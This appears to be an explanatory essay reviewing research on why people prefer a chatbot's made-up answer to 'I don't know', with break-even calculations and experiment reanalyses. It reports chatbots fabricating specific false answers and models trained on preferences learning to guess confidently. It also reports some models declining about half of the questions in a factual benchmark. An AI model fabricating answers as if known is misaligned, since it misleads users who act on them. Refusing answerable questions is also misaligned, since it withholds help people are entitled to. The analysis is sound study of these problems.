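# Why people prefer a made-up answer to "I don't know", and how to evaluate AI assistants that should admit ignorance

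## The choice between a guess and an admission of ignorance

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from very large collections of text, and people use them to look up facts. When a question goes beyond what a model has learned, it can guess or reply "I don't know". Experiments have found that people often prefer the guess, sometimes even when they know it is false. Companies train their models partly on people's preferences, so the models can learn to guess confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

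Even a more capable model will have to either guess or admit ignorance on some questions. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable however capable the model is. Current models differ greatly in how they handle the gaps in their knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it did not get right.

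### Four replies to one question

In November 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, an association for people who work in film and television. None of the chatbots gave it. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. A person who asks this question could get any of these replies:

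- A correct answer: "The Production Guild of Great Britain."
- A fabricated answer: "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", with the added detail that it is a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. This was Claude's reply.
- A hedged answer: "It might be a British guild of some kind, but I'm not sure."
- An admission of ignorance: "I don't know."

A fabricated answer, which many researchers call a hallucination, is a specific, false answer that a model gives as if it were known. A hedged answer expresses doubt in words or numbers. Researchers also call an admission of ignorance an abstention.

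A guess differs from a fabricated answer because a guess can turn out to be right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. One of the dates could have been correct by luck, and the person asking would have had no way to tell that it was a lucky guess. The paper also suggests an alternative to guessing or abstaining. A model can give a less specific answer, such as "Sometime in autumn", when it has no more precise information.

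Refusal is broader than admission of ignorance because it covers every reply that declines to answer, for any reason. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists three reasons to decline: the question has no answer, the model has too little confidence in its answer, or the question or the answer conflicts with human values. Only the last is a matter of policy, so a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may well have the information.

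A refusal often leaves its reason unclear. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed some participants only the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question." Others saw the same refusal with a reason, for example that the AI had found conflicting information. The sentence alone could mean that the question was forbidden or that it was too hard. People who dislike it may be objecting to what they assume is a rule, in which case we would learn little about how they feel about ignorance.

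### Five things that "prefer" can mean

Researchers have measured people's preferences in at least five ways: what people say they want in principle, which of two replies they choose, how satisfied they are with a reply, how much they trust the system, and what they do with the answer. The results can conflict, even for the same people.

*Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) found a sharp conflict between what people said they wanted and what they chose. In one experiment, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 to the statement that it is important for ChatGPT to provide only accurate information, and 1.25 to the statement that it should provide information even if it is incorrect. Yet when they chose between a false answer and an admission of ignorance, they took the false answer about 68% of the time, even though the instructions had told them that one reply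 contained false information and the other acknowledged a lack of knowledge. The paper compares this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then eat junk food.

People rate their satisfaction with a single reply, without an alternative to compare it to. Nahar and colleagues asked "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" and had people rate the accuracy of each answer separately. Participants rated fabricated answers as less accurate than true ones, but they were still more satisfied with fabricated ones than with refusals. When the same participants rated the AI system as a whole, occasional refusals made no significant difference on average. A study would therefore have concluded that refusals do real damage to a product if it had asked only about satisfaction, but that they do none if it had asked only for the overall rating.

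*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows earlier research in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about how to act. Someone with a deadline may copy an answer from a chatbot they distrust, while someone who trusts a chatbot may still look up the answer because the matter is important. Trust and choice also conflicted in the experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, where participants commented that an admission of ignorance increased their trust in ChatGPT, but most of the choices went to the false answer.

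More trust is not always better for the user, either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when its answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Of the five measures, reliance probably matters most to the user, since a false answer does harm when somebody acts on it. Reliance is also hard to observe, because conversation records contain the user's next message but rarely show what the user believed or did next.

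### When a guess is worth having

Wanting a guess can be rational. To call the preference a bias, we need a standard for when a guess is worth having, which a simple calculation provides.

Suppose that a right answer is worth *b* to the person who asks, that a wrong answer which the person believes costs *c*, and that no answer is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is right. The guess gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is worth

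*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is greater than 0 only when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. A guess is worth more than no answer only if its chance of being right is above this level. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer that the person believes is worth −3, the break-even confidence is 0.75. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the person would be better off with "I don't know" even though the guess is more likely right than wrong.

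The result depends heavily on the cost of an error. With *b* = 1:

| Cost of a believed error (*c*) | Break-even confidence | Average worth of a guess with *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose using the same threshold to score tests of AI models. They point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. So there is no single level of confidence at which a model should start answering.

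A model can also abstain too often by this threshold. If it is 90% likely to be right and replies "I don't know", a person with *b* = 1 and *c* = 3 loses an answer worth 0.6 on average. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, has examples of both too much guessing and too much abstaining. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave answers that matched the facts on 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined to answer much more often, so it fabricated answers to 30% of the questions, compared with about 59% for Gemma. With a penalty of 3 per error, a person who asked a hundred questions and believed every answer would end up with about −51 from Llama and −137 from Gemma. With no penalty, the two models would be worth the same. Two more capable models, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of the questions, which severely limits their usefulness.

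Setting the value of not answering at 0 is a simplification. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model also tells the user where to find reliable information, and that has some value. If not answering is worth *a*, the break-even becomes (*a* + *c*)/(*b* + *c*). With *a* = 0.2 and the other values unchanged, it rises from 0.75 to 0.8. If delay is harmful, *a* is negative and the break-even falls.

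In at least three situations, it is reasonable to want a guess that may well be wrong. The most obvious is when a wrong answer does little or no harm, as in a pub quiz with no penalty for errors.

A guess can also be worthwhile when it is easy to check. The penalty *c* applies only to errors that the person believes. Suppose that a check always catches an error but reduces the guess's value by *k*. The guess is then worth *pb* − *k*, which is positive whenever *p* is greater than *k*/*b*. If *k* is 0.1, the guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.5 instead of −0.6. A suggested meaning for PGGB takes a few seconds to look up, so even a poor guess can be a useful start. A guess about what someone said in an unrecorded meeting can't be checked so easily.

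People can also reasonably want a guess if the model labels it as one. A reply such as "60% likely to be the Production Guild of Great Britain" lets each person decide whether to use the guess based on how much a wrong answer would matter, so somebody doing a crossword might use it while somebody writing a contract sets it aside. For this to work, the model must be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 60% of the answers it labels as 60% likely should be correct.

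A fabricated answer prevents the calculation because it hides *p*. The reader sees the same assured sentence whether the model had strong evidence or none, and has to rely on a general impression of the model's reliability. Even an accurate impression can mislead. For example, a model might answer 78 of 80 easy questions correctly, but only 12 of 20 hard ones. It is right 90% of the time overall, well above the break-even of 0.75, so believing every answer looks sensible. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, the easy questions contribute 78 − 6 = 72 and the hard ones 12 − 24 = −12. The user ends up with 60, but would have had 72 if the model had admitted ignorance on the hard questions. Because the total is still well above zero, nothing prompts the user to notice the loss.

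Asking a question again, or in a different way, can often reveal that a model is unsure of its answer. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays were strong evidence that it was guessing, but a person who asked once would have seen only one of them. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. Models made up a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked for one, but wrongly affirmed that the concept existed only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it did. A model can therefore define a concept whose existence it would have denied if asked.

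By this standard, a preference for a guess is a bias when the person favours it even though its chance of being right is below their own break-even. This is hard to establish from a choice in a survey. Participants in the experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues earned 50 cents and lost nothing if ChatGPT was wrong, so their break-even was close to 0, and any guess that might be right was worth taking. But they knew that the answer was false and were unlikely to be misled by it, so as information it was worth the same as "I don't know". They should therefore have been indifferent, and something else has to explain why about two thirds of the choices favoured the same option.

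### Four terms from psychology

Psychology offers several candidates for that explanation, and they affect different parts of the calculation.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Someone who suspects that PGGB is a financial product will find Claude's guess that it is an investment fund more plausible than it is, and so will overestimate *p*.

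Cognitive load is the demand a task places on limited attention and working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A person who reads a long reply while doing something else has little capacity left to judge whether it is true.

Effort aversion, or cognitive load aversion, is the tendency to choose the option that needs less thinking. It makes checking an answer feel more burdensome, and it makes "I don't know" unattractive because the person who asked still has to find the answer.

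Need for closure is a person's desire for a definite answer and dislike of open questions. Psychologists measure it by questionnaire. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate how well six statements described them, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain". For someone with a strong need for closure, being left without an answer is unpleasant in itself, so *a* is below 0. It seems fair to count that discomfort, but it doesn't justify every guess. If *a* is −0.5, the break-even falls from 0.75 to 0.625, and the guess with a 60% chance of being right is still not worth taking.

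## Experiments that compare false answers with admissions of ignorance

People who choose a false answer over "I don't know" may believe the answer. An experiment has to rule out this belief, or at least measure it, before it can show that people prefer a falsehood to an admission of ignorance. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues told participants that one of the replies was false. Nahar and colleagues let participants judge for themselves and asked how accurate each answer seemed.

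### Choosing a reply known to be false

The experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues appear to be the first direct test. The researchers recruited 71 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person saw five pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events that ChatGPT did not know about. One reply in each pair acknowledged that ChatGPT might not know the answer, and the other gave false information. Participants knew this from the instructions, and an admission of ignorance is easy to recognise. They preferred the false reply in 247 of 355 choices (69.6%).

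Another 80 people made the same kind of choice, but afterwards the reply they had rejected disappeared, and they had to say whether a particular sentence in the one they had chosen was true or false. If they got it wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. The researchers wanted to see whether people would choose differently if they had to take some responsibility for the choice. The results hardly changed, with people choosing the false reply 273 times out of 400 (68.25%).

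The delay was a weak incentive, though. Participants got the question right 85% of the time after choosing the false reply and 92% of the time after choosing the admission of ignorance. At those rates, they waited an average of about 4.5 seconds after the false reply and 2.4 seconds after the admission. With a difference of only about two seconds, the result is weak evidence of what people would do if a false answer could cost them money or make them miss a flight.

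The question is more useful as a check on whether participants understood what they were choosing. If we leave out every choice that led to a wrong answer, 232 choices of the false reply and 117 of the admission remain, so the false reply still accounts for 66%. Because there were only two options, some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses. If there were as many lucky guesses as wrong answers, and we leave those out too, the share is 64%. Misunderstanding can therefore explain only a small part of the preference.

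Two more experiments, with 74 and 75 people, tested whether participants wanted to know which parts of a ChatGPT reply were false. Participants saw an unmarked version in ordinary text and a marked version, in which true statements were bold and underlined, false ones were grey and crossed out, and opinions were in regular type. In the first experiment, they preferred the unmarked version in 223 of 370 choices (60%). In the second, where they also had to answer a question about the reply and risked the 30-second delay, they chose it in 192 of 375 (51%).

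Participants commented that the marked version was more convenient for checking facts, while the unmarked one looked neater. Although choosing the unmarked version seems to waste available information, someone who isn't going to use that information loses nothing by picking the neater page. These two experiments may measure how people feel about crossed-out text more than how they feel about falsehoods.

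### Counting people instead of choices

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues used a statistical test that treats all 355 choices as independent. But 71 people made five choices each, and someone who dislikes "I don't know" in one pair will probably dislike it in the next. If everyone made the same choice all five times, the data would be equivalent to only 71 independent choices. The real number is somewhere between 71 and 355, so it is worth checking whether the results would still hold with 71.

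The check uses *z*, the number of standard errors between the observed share and an even split. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if *z* is above 1.96. When each of *n* people counts once, the standard error is 0.5/√*n*. For 71 people, the standard error is 0.059, so *z* is (0.696 − 0.5)/0.059, or about 3.3.

| Reply that participants could choose | People | Share of choices | *z*, counting every choice | *z*, counting each person once |
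|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reply instead of an admission | 71 | 69.6% | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| The same, with a question and possible delay | 80 | 68.25% | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Unmarked version instead of a marked one | 74 | 60.3% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| The same, with a question and possible delay | 75 | 51.2% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

People still clearly prefer the false reply when both groups are combined and each person is counted once. The share is 69%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 76%. A reward model trained on choices like these would learn to score the false reply higher.

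The preference for unmarked text is not statistically significant, because a split at least that uneven would come up by chance about 8% of the time. The preference fell from 60% to 51% when participants faced a question and a delay, which the paper interprets as a shift towards the marked version when people have to verify what they read. The fall is weak evidence for that, because *z* for the difference between the two groups is only 1.1 on the cautious count.

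The paper also breaks the choices down by gender and education, but these tables contain errors that make them too unreliable to show who prefers false answers. For the 80 people who faced the delay, the choices total 405 in one table and 404 in another, although there were only 400. In the gender table for the 71 people who did not, the totals for the false reply and the admission are swapped.

### Principles and simulated participants

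The ratings of 4.8 and 1.25 that conflicted sharply with people's choices came from the group that faced the delay. The other group's averages were 4.11 and 3.17, so they leaned slightly towards agreeing that ChatGPT should provide information even if it is incorrect. Yet the two groups chose the false reply almost equally often. If principles had much influence on the choices, the group with the stricter principles should have chosen the admission of ignorance more often.

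Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the age, gender and education of each real participant and asked it to choose as that person would. The simulated participants preferred the admission of ignorance 70.8% of the time without the delay and 87.4% with it, compared with 30.4% and 31.75% for the real ones. A company that tested its replies on such simulated users would have wrongly concluded that most people prefer an admission of ignorance. The researchers used a version of ChatGPT from late 2024, and newer models might imitate people better.

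### Satisfaction when people have to judge for themselves

Nahar and colleagues created a situation closer to ordinary use, in which nobody tells the reader what is false. In February 2026 they recruited 599 people in the United States, who each rated 18 replies from what looked like a live AI system. Participants learned only at the end that many of the answers were fabricated and that the study was about refusals.

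The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection of general questions, many about popular misconceptions. They included whether lawyers may lie for a client and what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a true and a fabricated answer to each question, both two short sentences long. For example, the true answer about lawyers was that they must follow strict rules against dishonesty, while the fabricated one was that they may exaggerate details if it helps the case. Different participants saw different versions, so neither the topic nor the length can explain why people liked one kind of answer better.

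One of the five groups saw nine true answers, nine fabricated ones and no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals each, and the other two saw four each, with the rest split equally between true and fabricated answers. In each pair, one group saw refusals without a reason, while the other saw refusals that gave one, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

| Group | Satisfaction with true answers (1 to 5) | With fabricated answers | With refusals |
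|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Every group that saw refusals ranked the three kinds of reply in the same order. Participants rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and that of fabricated answers at about 3.1.

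But 3.1 is the middle of the scale, so participants had not rejected the fabricated answers, although they were suspicious of them. They lost nothing by believing a false answer, so their break-even confidence was close to 0, and their ratings are what we should expect from people who think sensibly about guesses. The experiments of Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, by contrast, show that some of the preference remains even when the answer has no chance of being right.

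Ratings of satisfaction with "the AI's answer" are also hard to interpret when the AI has not given one. A rating of 1.2 may reflect annoyance, or only the fact that the question went unanswered. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none at all, the average was 3.03 out of 5, which is almost exactly neutral, and opinions varied widely. Participants gave very low ratings to individual replies but did not, on average, show a strong general preference for getting an answer.

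### When a reason helps

When the AI refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was small enough to be chance. It made no difference whether the reason was too little information or conflicting information.

Repetition might explain why the reasons stopped working. People who saw two refusals read each reason once, while people who saw four read each reason twice, in the same words. A reason may have looked like a stock excuse the second time. Alternatively, participants may have tolerated a couple of unanswered questions but expected a competent system to answer most questions about chewing gum and phone chargers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

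Even rare refusals with a reason lowered satisfaction. The average over all 18 replies was 3.21 in that group, compared with 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals, a difference that was only just significant. The comparison is a little unfair to refusals, because they replaced true answers as often as fabricated ones, whereas a good model would refuse only when it was about to be wrong. If each kind of reply kept the same rating, nine true answers, seven fabricated ones and two refusals with a reason would average 3.26. This is still below 3.38, so a company that cared only about average satisfaction would do better to let the model fabricate.

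When a model refuses a request for policy reasons, people's reactions also depend heavily on how it handles the request. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. If this also holds for admissions of ignorance, an experiment that tests only one wording of "I don't know" may measure reactions to the wording more than reactions to the admission.

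### Refusing did not make other answers more believable

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusing some questions makes an AI model's other answers more credible. An honest expert who sometimes says "I don't know" may seem more trustworthy the rest of the time, and a similar effect for AI models would have helped offset the loss of satisfaction from refusals. Participants who saw no refusals rated the accuracy of true answers at 3.98, and those who saw some rated it between 3.86 and 3.92. For fabricated answers, the ratings were 3.06 without refusals and between 3.05 and 3.16 with them. None of these differences was significant. Participants also did not think that a system that sometimes refused was more confident when it did answer.

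However, the systems that refused some questions were no more accurate on the ones they answered. Exactly half of the answers were false in every group, whether the system gave 18, 16 or 14, so participants would have been wrong to treat refusals as a sign of reliability. The result shows that people don't take refusals alone as evidence of good judgement. To test whether people would reward a model for refusing the questions it was likely to get wrong, researchers would need to make the remaining answers more accurate as the number of refusals rose. They would probably also need to let participants find out which answers were right, so that participants could notice the improvement.

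After all 18 replies, participants gave the AI overall ratings on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. On a five-point scale, the system without refusals scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). Refusals may therefore have damaged the system's reputation somewhat, but probably by no more than about a quarter of a point.

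### Need for closure

Nahar and colleagues found that people with a strong need for closure disliked refusals about as much as people with a weak one, although we might expect them to dislike refusals more. Satisfaction was 1.96 points higher for answers than for refusals among people one standard deviation below the average need for closure, and 1.93 points higher among people one standard deviation above it.

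Need for closure did make a difference to the overall ratings of the system:

| Need for closure | System that never refused (1 to 5) | Systems that refused, average of four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.06 | 3.30 |
| Average | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| High | 3.64 | 3.23 |

Participants with a high need for closure rated the refusing systems 0.41 points below the one that always answered, a significant difference. Those with a low need for closure rated the refusing systems higher, though that difference could be chance. People with a high need for closure rated the refusing systems nearly the same as everybody else did, but they rated the system that always answered 0.58 points higher than people with a low need did. The paper describes this as a more negative evaluation of refusing systems, which is true relative to the system that always answered. It seems more accurate to say that people with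 a high need for closure evaluated the system that always answered more positively.

The people who were most impressed by the system that never refused were also somewhat worse at recognising when it was wrong. The gap between accuracy ratings for true and fabricated answers fell from 0.93 points at the low level to 0.72 at the high level.

Need for closure was more clearly linked to harsh views when participants judged AI refusals in general, for example as frustrating or a sign of failure. Among those who had seen four refusals without a reason, the average rating was 2.97 at a low need for closure and 3.77 at a high need, where 5 is the most negative. Opinions were less negative when refusals came with reasons, particularly among people with a high need for closure. The researchers present this part of the study as exploratory.

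### When people have to use the answer

An earlier experiment found no penalty for a system that abstained. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether short phrases came from descriptions of a laptop or of a jacket, with suggestions from a fictional computer program. Twenty of the phrases were clear, such as a wish for lots of memory, and the program always labelled them correctly. The other ten were ambiguous, such as a preference for quality over brand. For these, one group saw correct suggestions, another saw wrong ones, and a third saw none because the program abstained.

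| Program's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Ambiguous phrases that participants labelled correctly | Perceived competence (1 to 7) | Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| Abstained | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestions | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Participants did far better without a suggestion than with a wrong one, which led them to do worse than a coin toss would have. Yet 56% of those who saw wrong suggestions reported that the suggestions had not affected their decisions. Participants also rated the program that misled them as highly as the one that helped.

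The abstaining program's ratings did not differ significantly from the others. But with 108 people in three groups, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in ratings. The data are compatible with the abstaining program having a true competence rating as much as 0.6 points below the program that gave wrong suggestions.

Abstaining may have done so little harm here for several reasons. The researchers had told participants in advance that the program would not reach a decision on some phrases, and participants could see that those phrases were difficult. Most importantly, participants had each phrase in front of them and could judge it without the program. Somebody who asks a chatbot for an unfamiliar fact and gets "I don't know" usually has no other information to use. The result may therefore apply better to a doctor reading a scan with software than to a person looking something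 up.

### Refusals in everyday use

Participants in all these experiments judged replies to questions that researchers had chosen. On the website Chatbot Arena, users send their own questions to two models, then vote for the reply they prefer or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, using a classifier to sort the replies by type.

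| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The paper is mainly about ethical refusals, which suffered the largest penalty, but we can learn little from them about how users react to ignorance. Technical refusals are more relevant. They include replies in which the model lacks an ability or lacks information, such as the current price of gold. Technical refusals won 16% of the time overall, and 13% when the other reply was an ordinary answer.

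These votes show only that users prefer an answer of unknown quality to a technical refusal, not that they prefer fabricated answers. Pasch did not check whether the winning replies were true, and many of them were probably good. If one model didn't know something and the other answered correctly, the user was right to vote for the answer.

The disclaimers resemble hedged answers. One, for example, says it can't predict a football team's lineup for certain but suggests a likely one based on past matches. Disclaimers won 30% of the time, not far below ordinary answers. Users seem to have objected much more to getting no answer than to an expression of doubt. Longer technical refusals did no better than short ones, but those that stayed closer to the content of the user's question won slightly more often.

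Votes show which reply people prefer, but not whether a refusal makes them stop chatting. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this using records of real conversations. A chatbot's replies vary at random, so the same model sometimes answers a prompt and sometimes refuses a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases to estimate how much a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message. Each of the 13 samples consisted of one model's conversations from one source. Refusals lowered the chance by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven samples and had no clear effect in the other six. The analysis covers only prompts that a moderation system had rated as at least slightly risky, so most of these refusals were probably due to policy.

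Kireyev's method matters more for this topic than his numbers. With the model Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap shrank to about 3 points and could have been chance, because people who sent the kind of prompt the model refused tended to leave early anyway. A company that used its own records to study how users react to "I don't know" could make the same error, because models admit ignorance more often on hard questions, and people who ask hard questions may behave differently whatever reply they get.

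Whether users continue a conversation is also an uncertain sign of how they feel. A person may leave because the answer was what they needed. In one sample of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, 78% of users' messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, so those users stayed because they had not got what they wanted.

### Stakes, curt replies and forced choices

None of these studies penalized people for believing a false answer, and the participants on Mechanical Turk and in the study by Nahar and colleagues had not asked the questions themselves. This could bias the results in either direction. A false answer is easier to choose when people have no use for the answer, because it doesn't harm them. But they also lose nothing by not getting an answer, while a person who urgently needs one might be much more frustrated by "I don't know". An experiment could measure both effects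 by having people ask their own questions and paying them according to what they did with the answers.

The refusals in the study by Nahar and colleagues were also very unhelpful. Each was one sentence long, while the answers were two, and even the refusals that gave a reason didn't suggest what to do next. People might react quite differently to a reply that explained what the model did know and where to find the rest. The low ratings of these curt refusals therefore don't measure how much people dislike ignorance itself.

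On Mechanical Turk, participants had to choose one reply even if they had no preference. On Chatbot Arena, users could declare a tie, and they did so in 39% of the comparisons that involved a technical refusal. Suppose that people with no preference also made 39% of the choices between a false reply and an admission of ignorance. The false reply received 69.6% of those choices and the admission 30.4%. If the indifferent people all picked the false reply because it was longer, 30.6% of all choices reflected a real preference for it, almost the same as the share for the admission. If they instead split evenly between the replies, 82% of the people with a real preference favoured the false one. A "no preference" option would have shown which estimate is closer to the truth.

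## How detail, fluency and confidence pass for knowledge

Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues gave fabricated answers middling ratings for accuracy. They had nothing to check the answers against. Readers in that position can see only how detailed an answer is, how precise its figures are, how smoothly it reads and how sure it sounds.

In people, detail, fluency and confidence usually go with knowledge because they are hard to produce without it. Someone who has never studied medieval shipbuilding soon runs out of things to say about it, and most people hesitate when they are unsure. A listener can therefore infer from these features that the speaker knows the subject, and from this that the answer is probably true. The first inference fails with a language model, which can write a detailed and confident paragraph as easily without the information as with it.

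Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that half of the people who might answer a question know the subject. Of those who know it, 80% give a detailed answer, compared with 20% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a person who gives a detailed answer knows the subject is

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose that a model also knows the subject half of the time, but gives a detailed answer 95% of the time whether it knows or not. The same calculation puts the chance that the model knows the subject at 0.5, so the detail is no evidence that it does. A reader who is used to people will still put the chance at 0.8. If the break-even confidence is 0.75, this reader will accept an answer that isn't worth accepting.

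### Why a fuller account feels likelier

Every added detail is one more thing that can be wrong. If an answer contains four independent details and each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The details of a real answer are rarely independent, since a model that names the right organisation will probably also get its country right. If all four details are true or false together, the chance rises to 80%, which is the maximum because the whole answer can't be more likely to be true than any one of its details.

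People often judge the fuller account more likely anyway, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. But detail can impress a listener who doesn't make this error. Although detail lowers the chance that everything a person says is true, it can raise the chance that the person is right about the main point. A neighbour who says that the bakery has closed may be repeating a rumour. One who adds that it closed on Tuesday and that the owner has moved to Leeds has probably spoken to somebody who knows, even if the day is wrong.

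When a model gives details whether or not it has the information, the details are not evidence that it knows the answer, and each added detail can only make the whole answer less likely to be true. The closed-end structure and stock exchange listing that Claude added to its guess about PGGB were no evidence that PGGB was a fund.

The evidence that irrelevant detail persuades people is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Much of it concerns court witnesses. Bell and Loftus named the effect "trivial persuasion" in 1989, but Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites four later studies by Bell and Jones in which minor details had no significant effect on judgments of honesty. It also cites Wells and Leippe, who found that people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately. Jurors who trust a witness for remembering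 such details may therefore be trusting someone who is more likely to have identified the wrong person.

### Dense answers and friendly ones

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes how people reward chatbots for appearing thorough. Three researchers in communication and technology judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written them. They tended to favour dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or did not support the answer. One complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. Another objected that an answer named only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the question had asked for one.

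The last of the three rounds contained traps, including a question about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, which would have been an honest answer on its own, but then added a speculative list of changes UNESCO had made in the field. None of the evaluators reported a problem.

Three evaluators are too few to measure an effect, and they often disagreed. One gave an answer about a train journey the lowest possible score for relevance, another gave it the middle score, and the third gave it the highest. The answers also differed in many ways at once. Gemini wrote 1,551 words about the rights of delayed bus passengers, while the French chatbot Le Chat wrote 386, and a longer answer can score better because it contains something useful. Steyvers and colleagues, cited by Oliveira and colleagues, provide stronger evidence.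 They found that longer answers raised people's confidence even when the answers were less accurate.

A friendly, conversational style can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one of several prepared questions and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who used a highly conversational version found the information more credible than people who used a less conversational one.

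The researchers suggest this happens because conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. If so, a conversational style makes the source seem more like a person, which encourages readers to judge it by the rules that work for people. A small icon warning of possible errors did not reduce trust on its own. Trust fell only among users who clicked a button to check the information, although some of them may have been more suspicious from the start.

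### A near miss or a vague hit

Precision is easier to study than other kinds of detail because researchers can measure the width of a range. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had people rank estimates by preference. One example, retold in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), gave 140–150 and 50–300 as estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. The researchers told people that the right number was 159 and asked which estimate was better. Ninety per cent chose 140–150, although only the wider range contained 159.

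Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Their formula, as Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give it, assigns each estimate a score, and a lower score means a better estimate:

*L* = |*t* − *m*|/*g* + α ln *g*.

Here *t* is the true value, *m* is the midpoint of the range and *g* is its width. The first term measures the error relative to the precision the speaker claimed, so an error of 14 counts ten times as much in a range of 2 as in a range of 20. The second term penalizes vagueness using the logarithm of the width, so widening a range from 10 to 20 adds the same penalty as widening it from 100 to 200. The weight α, which Yaniv and Foster put at 0.74, sets how much vagueness matters compared with error.

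For 140–150, the score is 14/10 + 0.74 × ln 10 = 1.40 + 1.70 = 3.10. For 50–300, it is 16/250 + 0.74 × ln 250 = 0.06 + 4.09 = 4.15. The narrow range has the better (lower) score, and most people preferred it too.

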